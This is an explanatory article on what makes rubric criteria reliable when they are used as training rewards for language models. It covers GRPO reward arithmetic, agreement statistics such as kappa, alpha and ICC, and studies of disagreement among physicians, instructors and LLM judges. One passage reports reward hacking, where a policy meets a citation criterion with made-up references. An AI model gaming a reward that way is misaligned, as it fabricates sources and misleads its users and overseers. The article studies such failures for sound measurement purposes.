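# What makes rubric criteria reliable in open-ended reward modelling

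## How rubrics become rewards, and what reliability means

A rubric is a list of written criteria for scoring a piece of work. Teachers use rubrics to mark essays, and developers of large language models adopted them to grade their models' answers. More recently, developers have also used those grades as training rewards. A model under training writes several answers to a question, a second model checks each answer against the criteria, and the training procedure makes the better-scoring answers more likely. If two checkers reach different verdicts on the same criterion and the same answer, the reward depends partly on which checker was used, and the model learns from that difference as readily as from the quality of its answer.

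A criterion is one written requirement, which a rater considers separately from the others and usually marks as met or not met. A rater is whoever or whatever applies a criterion, such as a physician or a language model. A language model in this role is called the judge. The policy is the model being trained.

### Tasks without an answer key

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. In mathematics and programming, a short script can supply it by comparing the final answer with the known one or by running the code against tests. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that such verifiable rewards depend on problems with accessible ground-truth answers. Much of what people ask of language models, such as writing a short story, has no such answer. Two physicians can give a parent equally good advice in very different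 words, and a research report can be sound even if it selects different findings from those an expert would have picked.

An older approach is to train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at the company Scale AI, whose July 2025 paper *Rubrics as Rewards* gave the method its name, argue that such models rely on length and formatting and need many comparisons. Another approach is to ask a judge for an overall mark out of ten, but the judge must then decide what a seven means. A rubric breaks that overall judgement into several smaller questions.

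The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a set of criteria that are explicit, organised, separable, and open to independent and reproducible checking. It distinguishes analytic rubrics, which score a few broad dimensions, from atomic ones, which reduce each criterion to a single yes-or-no proposition. Reproducible checking is an odd thing to include in a definition, though, because a rubric's author can intend it, but only an experiment with several raters can show whether a given criterion has it.

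### From verdicts to a reward

Gunjal and colleagues took about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions and had OpenAI models write a rubric for each, based on a reference answer. The rubrics average 7.5 criteria. The policy, a small open model (Qwen2.5-7B), wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. When the judge takes the criteria one at a time, it gives about 120 verdicts per question and more than two million per dataset, so people can check only a sample.

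One of the published examples asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe metabolic acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The two criteria with the top weight of 5 require the answer to apply the correct formula and to recommend "about 150 mEq". Criteria with smaller weights reward explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first and showing the arithmetic. Most of this is easy to check, but if an answer recommends 130 mEq, the rater has to decide whether that counts as "about 150" and earns the 5 points.

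With positive weights only, the reward is the share of the available weight that the answer earned:

reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) ÷ (sum of all the weights)

Suppose a parent asks how to treat a child's fever, and the rubric has three criteria. The answer should tell the parent which signs call for urgent care (weight 5), give a dose by body weight (weight 3) and use plain language (weight 2). One answer meets the last two criteria, but its only advice on urgent care is "see a doctor if things get worse". A judge that accepts this as meeting the first criterion gives the answer 10/10, a reward of 1.0. A stricter judge gives the same answer 5/10, so disagreement on one criterion changes the reward by 0.5.

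A reward's effect on the policy depends on the rewards given to other answers to the same prompt. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the training algorithm that Gunjal and colleagues used, samples several answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers above the average more likely and answers below it less likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the signal therefore consists entirely of an answer's value relative to the others in its group.

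Take a group of four answers to the fever question, where A is the answer with the disputed sentence.

| Answer | Weights earned | Reward, lenient verdict on A | GRPO signal | Reward, strict verdict on A | GRPO signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 3, 2 (or 3, 2) | 1.0 | +1.45 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 5, 2 | 0.7 | +0.29 | 0.7 | +1.41 |
| C | 3, 2 | 0.5 | −0.48 | 0.5 | 0 |
| D | 3 | 0.3 | −1.26 | 0.3 | −1.41 |

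Changing the verdict on A alone changed the signal for all four answers. Under the strict verdict, training pushes hardest towards B, an answer that gives no dose. Subtracting the average removes any error that affects every answer in the group equally, so the harmful errors here are those that affect only some answers.

Many rubrics also list faults, with negative weights, and then the simple formula misbehaves. The bicarbonate rubric has positive weights that add up to 22 and one pitfall at −1. An answer that met every positive criterion and avoided the pitfall would score 22/21, slightly more than full marks. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, an open-source framework for rubric scoring, use a version that avoids this:

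if the rubric has any positive weights: reward = S ÷ W₊

if it has only penalties: reward = 1 + S ÷ W₋

S is the sum of the signed weights of all the criteria met, and an answer "meets" a penalty criterion when it makes the error described. W₊ is the sum of the positive weights and W₋ the total size of the penalties. Results below 0 become 0 and results above 1 become 1. Suppose the fever rubric gains a penalty of −4 for recommending aspirin. An answer that meets every positive criterion but recommends aspirin scores (10 − 4)/10 = 0.6. An answer that earns only the 3 points for the dose and also recommends aspirin gets (3 − 4)/10 = −0.1, which is raised to 0, so further errors would not lower its score.

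Inconsistent wording can also give a criterion the wrong sign. In training, Gunjal and colleagues phrased pitfalls positively ("The response avoids misinformation") and gave them a positive weight of 0.9. But in their printed examples, the medical pitfall describes a fault, the science pitfall describes the absence of one, and both have a weight of −1. Even if a judge reads both literally and correctly, one of them will produce the wrong reward, whichever sign the scoring code applies.

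### What Rubrics as Rewards asked of a rubric

Gunjal and colleagues list four properties a rubric should have. It should be based on expert guidance, ideally from human specialists or good stand-ins such as reference answers. It should cover several dimensions of quality, including common errors. It should weight criteria by importance, so that factual correctness counts for more than style. And each criterion should be self-contained, so that a rater can assess it on its own, without outside context or specialist knowledge.

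Of the four, only self-containment directly affects whether two raters will agree. The other three concern whether the rubric describes a good answer, and none of the four requires comparing the results when two raters apply the criteria.

The best variant beat training on a judge's direct mark out of ten by up to 31%, in relative terms, on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics by physicians. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, it gained up to 7%. GPT-4o-mini both graded the HealthBench answers and supplied the training rewards, so part of the larger gain may reflect what that particular judge tends to score highly. GPQA-Diamond gives cleaner evidence because it has an answer key. The best variant showed the judge the entire rubric and asked for one overall mark, which Gunjal and colleagues call implicit aggregation, instead of using the weighted sum.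 They found fixed weights brittle, though easier to interpret. For studying reliability, the weighted sum has the advantage of recording the verdict on each criterion, which shows where raters disagreed.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently an answer gets the same verdict across different raters, runs and equivalent wordings. Validity is how well the verdicts track the quality the rubric is supposed to measure.

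Raters will nearly always agree on whether an answer meets the criterion "The answer cites at least three sources", whether they check it today or next week. But a model can meet it with three made-up references, and training on the criterion rewards a policy for doing so. This is reward hacking, a rise in the measured reward without the improvement it is supposed to reflect. The criterion is therefore reliable but not valid. "The answer shows sound clinical judgement" describes what everyone wants, but it is less reliable because raters will interpret it differently. Reliability can't be traded freely for validity, because verdicts that are close to random don't measure the quality of the answer and so can't be valid either.

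A judge can have the same defect as the citation criterion. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on choosing the better of two answers. They note that a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly consistent but worthless. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave nearly the same verdicts on repeated runs, with a test–retest reliability above 0.95, but clearly favoured one position. Qwen 3 8B chose the answer in its favoured position about 69% of the time. An unbiased judge would have done so 50% of the time, because the experiment showed each pair in both orders. Different judges can also agree with one another without matching people's judgements.

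A claim of reliability therefore has to specify what is being varied. Researchers can rerun the same judge on the same text, substitute another judge or a person, reword the criterion without changing its meaning, have a second expert write a rubric for the same prompt from scratch, or change the question and the answers being scored. Each of these is a separate experiment, and a good result in one is weak evidence about the others. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) describes the most common confusion, which concerns agreement across repeated runs of one prompt. This agreement measures only the randomness of text generation, so a judge can give the same verdict on every run even if that verdict depends on how the instruction was phrased.

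Zhu also shows that a reliability figure can depend heavily on the choice of cases. He built 210 short answers to science questions, each with a ten-point checklist, so that he knew the correct verdict on every point. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged them, and 180 of its outputs were usable. He computed KR-20, a coefficient for how consistently the items of a checklist rank the answers, and got 0.522 on the judge's verdicts and 0.523 on the correct ones. A judge that made no errors would therefore have scored almost the same. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at its measured 4.72%, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending solely on how widely the answers varied in quality. Any such ratio falls when the answers are all about equally good, because there is little true difference to detect.

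Zhu had the correct verdicts and so could measure the judge's errors directly. The judge accepted 10.4% of missing points and rejected 0.1% of points that were present. This imbalance matters for training because an answer that omits a point can still earn credit for it.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose two raters apply one criterion to 100 answers.

| | Rater B: met | Rater B: not met | Total |
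|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: met | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| Rater A: not met | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

The simplest statistic is percent agreement, which is 85% here because the raters gave the same verdict on 85 of the 100 answers. A rater who marked every answer as met without reading it would agree with rater A on 88 answers, three more than rater B, who did read them.

Chance-corrected statistics exist to catch this. Cohen's kappa, the most common of them, is

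κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement that two raters would reach by guessing at their usual rates. Rater A says "met" 88% of the time and rater B 87%, so two guessers with those habits would both say "met" on 0.88 × 0.87 = 76.6% of answers and both say "not met" on 0.12 × 0.13 = 1.6%. That makes pₑ about 0.78, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.78) ÷ (1 − 0.78), or 0.31 before rounding the inputs. The raters covered a bit under a third of the distance from guessing to perfect agreement. The rubber stamp gets exactly 0.

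Real rubrics yield figures in this range and somewhat above it. Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash apply 931 criteria to research reports and found 78.5% raw agreement with a kappa of 0.53. The raw agreement is lower than in the table, but the kappa is much higher because the verdicts were more evenly split, so guessing would have produced only about 54% agreement. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), which describes training a model to write research plans, reports kappas of 0.37 to 0.42 among three frontier judges.

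Researchers disagree about how to interpret kappa when almost every answer meets a criterion. If two raters both say "met" on 95 of 100 answers and disagree on the other five, three in one direction and two in the other, they agree 95% of the time but kappa is slightly negative. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports similar cases and treats them as proof that raw agreement makes judges look better than they are. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion and omits kappa, on the grounds that it is known to collapse under skewed labels even when raters agree well. It instead reports PABAK and Gwet's AC1, which assume a lower rate of chance agreement when labels are skewed. PABAK, for instance, treats guessing as tossing a fair coin, one of several definitions of chance compared in *Measuring Agreement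 in Diagnostics*, a guide for medical researchers. For the hundred answers in the table above, kappa is 0.31, PABAK is 0.70 and AC1 is 0.81.

For a reward, the low kappa is the better guide to the criterion's reliability. GRPO learns from differences in score between answers, and on a criterion that most answers meet, those differences come from the few that fail. In the table, 20 answers got a "not met" from at least one rater, but only 5 got it from both. Still, 20 answers are too few to judge the criterion confidently, so when kappa is low on skewed data, it makes sense to collect more failing answers before rewriting anything.

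Raw agreement and kappa are also comparable only when they are calculated on the same items. Norman and colleagues found raw agreement 34 to 41 points above kappa for every judge on MT-Bench, a set of human choices between chatbot answers, and attribute the gap to chance. Their best judge had raw agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. On identical items, those figures would require chance agreement of 69%, roughly twice what three balanced labels (first answer, second answer, tie) would produce. The raw figure excludes comparisons that people called ties, but kappa probably includes them. If so, a good part of the gap comes from the difference in items rather than from chance.

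Like kappa, Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, which is estimated from the pooled verdicts of all raters. Alpha also works with more than two raters and with graded scales. With two raters and yes-or-no verdicts, it is very close to kappa, and for the table it is 0.32.

Total rewards are numbers, and their reliability is usually measured with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers. Its consistency form ignores a constant gap between raters, while its absolute agreement form counts the gap as error. If one judge gives four answers 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and another scores each answer 0.2 higher, consistency is 1 and absolute agreement is 0.77. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass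 correlation*, recommend computing both, since a consistency value above the absolute one reveals a systematic bias. GRPO subtracts the group average, so only consistency matters within one prompt, but checking rewards against a pass mark requires absolute agreement.

Studies that treat human verdicts as the truth often use macro F1. It gives the judge one score for "met" and another for "not met", then averages the two with equal weight. Each score combines the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that were right with the share of the human verdicts of that kind that the judge found. The table gives 0.91 for "met", 0.40 for "not met" and 0.66 overall. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, used macro F1 to choose among three candidate judges. Equal weighting keeps the more common verdict from dominating the result, but macro F1 doesn't correct for chance, and the rubber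 stamp would still score 0.47.

*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) studies chatbot replies to users who show signs of psychosis. The researchers preferred kappa to F1 because they expected their judges to give mostly negative verdicts and considered kappa more robust to such an imbalance. The seven criteria include whether a reply validates a delusion and whether it fails to refer the user to help. Kappa against the human consensus averaged 0.66 over three judges, but on single criteria it ranged from 0.34 for one judge to 1.00 for another. Errors were also uneven across criteria in Zhu's study, where five of 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 mistakes.

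## Where human raters disagree

Trained people, like language models, disagree about whether an answer meets a written requirement. Their disagreements give some indication of what better wording could fix.

### Physicians' verdicts on HealthBench

HealthBench, the set of clinical conversations on which Gunjal and colleagues tested their trained model, contains a large record of such disagreements. Arora and colleagues published it in 2025 with the help of 262 physicians. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. To check the automatic grading, 186 of the physicians gave yes-or-no judgments on whether chatbot replies met a given criterion.

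Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 physician verdicts. They cover 34 criteria and 29,511 cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one reply. Most cases had two graders and none had more than five. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

Arora and colleagues reported agreement of 55% to 75%, both among physicians and between physicians and the model grader, GPT-4.1. These figures can't be plain percentages of matching verdicts on the same cases, because the physicians split on 22.5% of cases and so were unanimous on about 78%, which is above the whole range. The range looks more like macro F1, which Borgohain and Mariathas give as 0.57 to 0.73 among physicians, depending on the conversation's theme, and 0.709 for GPT-4.1.

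Physicians marked 77% of the cases as met, so two raters guessing at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. Corrected for chance, agreement among the physicians is roughly 0.37. GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another, but their agreement is a modest standard.

### Dividing up the variance

Arora and colleagues attributed the disagreement to several causes, including ambiguous criteria, ambiguous conversations, and differences in physicians' specialties, risk tolerance and reading of the instructions. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to measure how much each contributes. They treated every verdict (1 for met, 0 for not met) as the sum of an overall average, adjustments for the physician and the criterion, and a remainder. The physician accounted for 2.4% of the variance in verdicts, the criterion for 15.8% and the remainder for 81.8%.

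The physician's share reflects how strict each physician is overall. Most physicians passed replies at similar rates, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. No two of the 26 medical specialties had reliably different disagreement rates. Physicians who judged cases in their own field disagreed about as often as the others, but this test was weak because the researchers had to infer each physician's field from the cases they graded.

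Two physicians can be equally strict overall and still read a particular criterion differently. When Borgohain and Mariathas added a term for each pairing of physician and criterion, the share of variance attributed to the criterion fell by half. If the new term accounts for the other half, differences in how physicians read particular criteria explain about 8% of the variance, roughly three times as much as general strictness does.

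Because the model has no term for the reply, the remaining 81.8% of the variance includes both disagreement and real differences between good and bad replies that both graders recognised. With yes-or-no verdicts, the variance within a case is half the rate at which pairs of graders disagree, so a rate of 22% gives 0.11, or about 61% of the total variance of 0.18. Graders' general strictness accounts for 2.4 of those 61 points. Roughly, then, at most 59 of the 81.8 points can be disagreement, and at least 23 are differences between replies on which the physicians agreed.

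The criterion explains 15.8% of the variance mostly because replies meet some criteria more often than others, so this share doesn't measure disagreement either. If physicians unanimously passed every reply on one criterion and failed every reply on another, the criterion would explain all of the variance without any disagreement.

Borgohain and Mariathas therefore ran a second analysis of whether the graders split. The criterion explained 3.6% to 3.9% of the variance, depending on how they scored a split, and 6.9% in a version of the model designed for yes-or-no outcomes. Adding HealthBench's own labels for each criterion's theme and type to the first analysis hardly changed the amount of variance left unexplained.

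### Borderline answers and missing context

Two features of a case did help predict whether physicians would split. One was the quality of the reply, which Borgohain and Mariathas approximated by the share of "met" verdicts. Physicians split on 1.9% of cases where this share was above 94%, and on 38.5% where it was below half. Borgohain and Mariathas fitted a curve of split rate against quality and found an inverted U. They conclude from this that physicians agree about clearly good and clearly bad replies and disagree about borderline ones.

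Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because the quality measure comes from the same verdicts as the splits. If every physician passes a reply, there can be no split. When the researchers calculated quality without the case in question, it explained 3.0% of the variation instead of 8.3%. There is also less evidence about clearly bad replies, because the lowest band includes everything below one half, from outright failures to near misses. Still, the pattern fits older findings that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, in which pathologists interpreting breast biopsies reached 75.3% concordance overall but only 48% on borderline cases with atypical cells.

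Instructors scoring physics exams also disagreed more about partly correct work, but the gap is much smaller in points than in correlation. In *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses*, Tang, Ambrose and Cheng (2026) asked four instructors to score ten handwritten solutions. The intraclass correlation was 0.92 for the seven very strong or very weak solutions and 0.28 for the three in the middle. Most of that drop arises because the three middling solutions had similar average totals, from 11.5 to 14.25 out of 18, and a narrow range lowers the coefficient even when raters disagree no more than usual. The standard deviation among the four instructors averaged 2.1 points on the middling solutions and 1.5 on the others.

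The other useful predictor of disagreement was missing information. In a separate exercise, physicians had agreed on the kind of uncertainty in each of 711 HealthBench prompts. Borgohain and Mariathas grouped the prompts by these labels and compared how often graders disagreed in each group.

| Kind of prompt | Cases | Graders split | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 (reference) |
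| Only real medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 (0.82–1.25) |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 (2.13–3.06) |

Graders split on 28% of cases where the prompt had missing context and agreed on the other 72%, so the odds of a split were 0.28 ÷ 0.72 = 0.39. That is about 2.55 times the odds for prompts with no uncertainty, which were 0.15. A second set of labels recorded only whether a prompt gave enough context. Under those labels, graders also split more often when context was insufficient, on 35.3% of cases compared with 25.8% when it was sufficient.

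The fever question suggests why this might happen. Suppose the parent doesn't mention the child's age. A newborn with a fever needs urgent assessment, while "see a doctor if things get worse" may be adequate advice for a healthy eight-year-old. Two physicians who picture children of different ages will then judge the same sentence differently, and stating the age in the prompt would remove the difference. But when medical knowledge is unsettled, both physicians may know this and agree that a good reply should include that caveat.

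This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't prove it. Nobody added or removed information in a prompt to see whether verdicts changed. The reported regression also doesn't adjust for the criterion. If physicians judged prompts with missing context against criteria that are harder to apply, such as whether the reply asked for the right details, the criteria would explain some of the gap. Across HealthBench, graders disagreed most often on cases about seeking context (30.0%) and least often on cases about expressing uncertainty (19.2%).

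### Does the wording matter?

Borgohain and Mariathas also tested the effect of wording. Three language models sorted the requirements within each criterion into factual, procedural and evaluative ones. The 34 criteria had 30 distinct texts, which contained 74 requirements, and the models classified about 70% of these as evaluative by majority vote. An increase of one standard deviation in a criterion's share of evaluative requirements raised the odds that physicians would split by about 22%. Yet this share, the length of the criterion and the length of the reply together explained only 1.2% of the variation. The researchers conclude that better rubrics alone won't raise the upper limit on physician agreement.

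Their figures are weaker support for that conclusion than they appear, mainly because most cases had only two graders. Imagine a reply that half of all physicians would pass and half would fail. No case could be more contested, but two physicians chosen at random would still agree on it half the time. Even someone who knew exactly how contested every case was couldn't predict all the splits. If the graders are random draws from the same pool and split on 22.5% of cases, the most that such perfect knowledge could explain is

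(0.5 − 0.225) ÷ (1 − 0.225) ≈ 35%

of the variance. The rest depends on which two physicians happened to grade the case, and on how each was judging that day. The criterion's 3.9% should therefore be compared with a maximum of about 35%, and it comes to roughly a ninth of what anything could explain.

A small share of variance can also correspond to a large difference in rates. The criterion explains 3.9% of the variance in whether physicians split on a case, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points between criteria. A criterion one standard deviation below the average would divide physicians on about 14% of cases, and a criterion one standard deviation above it would divide them on about 31%. That difference is the relevant figure for someone choosing between two criteria. Similarly, missing context doubled the rate of splits while explaining only 3.4% of the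 variation.

Borgohain and Mariathas ran a regression across the 34 criteria, rather than the individual cases, and it explained 19% of the variation in disagreement rate. With so few criteria, this is only a rough estimate. The simple correlation between evaluative wording and disagreement was 0.31, just short of statistical significance. The measure of wording was also noisy, and such noise usually makes a real effect look smaller. One of the three models labelled 71% of the requirements evaluative and another labelled 91%, and their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.43.

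The criteria may also have been too alike for wording to show its full effect. Borgohain and Mariathas call them "consensus criteria" but don't describe how Arora and colleagues chose them. If physicians had to agree on a criterion before it entered the set, the most contentious ones were excluded, which narrowed the range. The findings would then be weak evidence about the thousands of unreviewed criteria that a language model writes for a training run.

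Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) held workshops with blind and low-vision people in the United Kingdom and with residents of two Indian states, then turned their views into rubrics for generated images (*Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*). The researchers left out criteria on which participants strongly disagreed, including one about red reflective tape on a guide cane. Measuring agreement on the finished rubric would therefore not reveal the dispute about the tape.

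When two physicians disagree on a case, they may hold different but stable views, or either might give a different verdict on another day. The HealthBench data can't separate these explanations, because each case had only two graders and no physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that day-to-day inconsistency could make up 20% to 40% of the remainder, based on a study in which pathologists who saw the same atypical biopsy twice gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time. If physicians are similarly inconsistent, some of their disagreement would persist however the criteria were worded. But a vague criterion could itself cause inconsistency, because a rater may read it one way today and another way next week.

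### Which criteria divide raters

Studies with a wider mix of criteria report much larger differences in agreement. In Tang and colleagues' study, four instructors scored solutions to a physics problem about a stone thrown from the roof of a library. The task was to work out how long the stone takes to land, how fast it is moving when it does, and whether it lands in a nearby pool. The instructors wrote the rubric together and practised on other solutions before scoring. They rated six skills from 0 (no attempt) to 3 (mastery), giving each solution one score per skill.

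The intraclass correlation was 0.93 for recognising that the problem involves constant acceleration, 0.89 for converting vectors into components and 0.84 for choosing the projectile equations. It fell to 0.63 for extracting the relevant information, 0.44 for identifying the applicable principles and 0.41 for carrying out the mathematical procedures. Although each line of algebra is either right or wrong, instructors had to give one score for all the mathematics in three linked parts. If a student uses the right method throughout but makes a sign error in the second part, the instructor has to decide whether that is "mastery" or "growing". Identifying principles posed a similar problem, because the evidence was spread across the whole solution and the rubric had no rule for combining it.

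Ten solutions are too few for precise estimates, and one recorded total of 20 exceeds the maximum of 18, so the data contain at least one error. Some coefficients may also have been low because students varied little on those skills. In a second round, the instructors used a checklist with points for specific steps, and the correlation for total scores rose from 0.88 to 0.94. But they scored a new set of ten solutions on redefined skills, so the checklist may not have caused the rise. Even with the checklist, agreement on one of the six skills was only 0.60.

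In *Exposía* (Zyska, Rozovskaya and colleagues, 2026), which gives the exact wording of its criteria, two instructors separately graded each of 55 draft research proposals by computer science students on 36 criteria. Raw agreement averaged 0.79, and Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.20. Raw agreement is the share of matching verdicts on yes-or-no criteria, and it includes partial credit for near misses on three-point scales.

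| Criterion | Raw agreement | Alpha | What the instructor had to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pages | 0.98 | 0.66 | Whether the draft keeps to the page limit |
| Schedule availability | 0.96 | 0.49 | Whether there is a timetable in chronological order |
| Bibliography consistency | 0.80 | 0.36 | Whether the references follow one style and are complete |
| Limits of the research question | 0.58 | 0.17 | Whether a bachelor's thesis could realistically answer it |
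| Difficulties of the method | 0.56 | 0.12 | Whether the draft describes likely problems clearly and offers solutions |
| Key literature (0–2) | 0.76 | 0.03 | Whether most of the sources are "highly relevant" |
| Details of the method | 0.49 | −0.01 | Whether the explanation is comprehensive and precise |

The instructors agreed on the details of the method no more often than they would have by chance. The scoring guide gives 0 points if the draft contains no additional explanation and 1 if the explanation is comprehensive and precise. Neither description fits a draft with some explanation that isn't comprehensive, and many drafts are presumably like this. The criterion on difficulties has the same gap between not mentioning problems and describing them precisely with concrete solutions. To score the research question, an instructor has to predict what a student could manage in a thesis,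 a judgment that depends on experience as much as on the text.

Checkable criteria could also be unreliable. All 55 drafts included the required title-page metadata, but agreement was only 0.80 because one instructor misapplied the check. Nearly every draft passed the check for using the template. The few disputes arose when a student had renamed a heading or the bibliography hadn't compiled properly, and the guide didn't specify whether these counted as violations. On a third criterion, whether the draft included a methodology, instructors disagreed about drafts with only a very short list of methods. To judge whether a methodology was present, they also had to decide how much of one was enough.

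Differences in instructions also contributed to the disagreement. The first group of instructors graded during the semester, when students' marks were at stake, and Zyska and colleagues told them to resolve doubts in the student's favour. The second group, mostly senior staff, graded later without this instruction. On the key literature criterion, the first group's scores averaged 0.64 points higher on a two-point scale. Some of the disagreement on that criterion may therefore reflect how lenient the graders were more than different views of which drafts were better.

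Another comparison suggests that shared instructions alone don't solve the problem. The instructors also graded students' reviews of one another's proposals on 24 criteria, and two members of the second group independently scored 60 of these reviews. Their average alpha was 0.13, the same as between the two groups. Alpha rose from 0.04 to 0.47 for the clarity of the review, but stayed near zero for whether the review conveyed the constraints of the task. On the constraints criterion, two instructors with the same instructions agreed only 53% of the time, and about 37% of the verdicts were negative, so skewed verdicts don't explain the low alpha.

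In their image study, Johnson and colleagues trace some disagreements to knowledge that the criterion's author had and the other rater lacked. For each of six objects, the researcher who had led the workshops and written the rubric scored 50 generated images, as did a colleague who hadn't worked with the participants. An image passed only if it met every criterion. Agreement on whether images passed ranged from 0.64 for the guide cane to 1.00 for a snake boat from Kerala. Both raters rejected all 50 images of the boat, so their perfect agreement is little evidence that its rubric is reliable.

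An all-or-nothing verdict can also hide disagreement about individual criteria. For the Kasavu saree, a white and gold garment from Kerala, the two raters agreed on 94% of the final verdicts. On the criterion that the saree "must not contain heavy embellishment", they agreed only 58% of the time. Most of the images failed some other requirement, so this disagreement seldom affected the verdict. In a weighted sum, each of those disagreements would have changed the score.

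Small wording changes could settle some of the disputes. One criterion for images of guide canes required the body to have "sections that are a white color". Its author counted any white section as enough and passed all 50 images, while the second rater expected at least two sections and failed six. Johnson and colleagues suggest writing "at least one section" instead.

The two raters interpreted "heavy embellishment" differently when scoring a saree. Workshop participants had accepted woven patterns in the saree's gold border but objected to extra decoration on the body of the garment. The author remembered this and scored accordingly, whereas the second rater took the criterion to rule out any embellishment. The raters also disagreed about whether a cane's pattern was too decorative and whether a boat was long and narrow enough. In these cases too, the author could often draw on what participants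 had said about particular images, but the second rater had only the written criterion.

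## How to word a criterion and how much to put in it

Changing "sections" to "at least one section" would settle the dispute about the guide cane because it takes a decision away from the rater. Most advice on wording criteria has the same purpose. It tells rubric writers to explain vague terms, supply facts and limits, take care with negation, give examples and test one thing per criterion. Researchers have checked some of these rules against people's verdicts, but others rest mainly on rubric writers' experience.

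### Which criteria divide two judges

Rao and Callison-Burch compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash as judges, using 931 criteria that AI researchers had written for 65 questions about their field. Both judges applied the criteria to reports from three research agents, built by OpenAI, Google and xAI, giving 2,793 pairs of verdicts. The judges disagreed on 600 pairs (21.5%). In 452 of the 600, Gemini marked the criterion as met and Claude did not, so the two differ partly in how lenient they are.

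Rao and Callison-Burch then sorted the criteria by keywords in their text.

| Kind of criterion | Pairs of verdicts | Judges disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical threshold | 30 | 36.7% |
| Critical analysis | 513 | 27.9% |
| Mentioning something | 1,107 | 21.5% |
| Explaining something | 2,061 | 21.1% |
| Comparison | 597 | 19.8% |
| Enumeration | 27 | 14.8% |
| Depth | 84 | 14.3% |

Critical-analysis criteria require a report to assess strengths, limitations or the quality of evidence. Judges disagreed on 27.9% of pairs for these criteria, compared with 20.0% for all the others together. The highest and lowest rates in the table, for thresholds and enumeration, are much less certain. The 30 threshold pairs come from only ten criteria, each applied to three reports. Even if the pairs were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 22% to 54% for thresholds and from 6% to 33% for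 enumeration. Rao and Callison-Burch warn that the categorisation is only descriptive. A criterion can belong to several categories, and the figures don't show that rewriting a criterion would make it more reliable.

Agreement also depended on the reports being judged. Kappa was 0.654 on reports from xAI's agent, which scored lowest, and 0.398 on reports from Google's, which scored highest. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that both judges could see what the weakest reports lacked. Physicians also disagreed less often on clear cases than on borderline ones, and rewording criteria will not remove all the borderline cases.

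### Vague terms

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) describes common faults in rubrics. In one of its examples, a summary of a study earns ten points for being "clear and sufficiently detailed". This criterion has no anchor, meaning text that ties a vague word to something a rater can look for. An anchor can be a checklist, a measurable limit, an example of what does or doesn't count, or a decision rule such as "a passage is clear if it defines the term and gives one example". A better version might give separate points for stating the number of participants, the main result and a limitation.

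Some terms are vague only to raters who lack information that other raters have. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested automatic judges on rubrics with graded levels, including one for essays by people learning English. The judges' scores were closest to those of human raters when the description of a level referred to something visible in the text. When the meaning of a description depended on the raters' habits or on the essays they usually read, every language model scored lower than the human raters. If "good cohesion" means good for a learner, the criterion should specify that. The study could not determine whether the lower scores came from reading the descriptions literally, from the models' shared training or from a reluctance to award top marks.

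Anchors also have limits. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that people from different political traditions understand terms such as "appropriate coverage" differently, and that a judge has to pick one meaning. Even a detailed definition leaves borderline cases. An anchor can reduce validity too, because a summary that states the participants, result and limitation may still be hard to follow. If readability matters, the rubric needs a separate criterion for it.

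### Thresholds and levels

The bicarbonate rubric left the rater to decide what counts as "about 150 mEq". Writing "Recommends between 140 and 160 mEq" instead would give every judge the same range to apply, although a clinician should choose that range.

A precise threshold can still be useless for comparing answers. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) describes a Korean writing rubric that gives the full 10 points for spelling and related conventions if errors stay below 1% of the word count. Every rating of an LLM-written essay reached this maximum. The criterion is therefore perfectly reliable for these essays, but it would contribute nothing under GRPO because it adds the same amount to every answer in a group. A threshold should fall within the range of quality that the policy actually produces.

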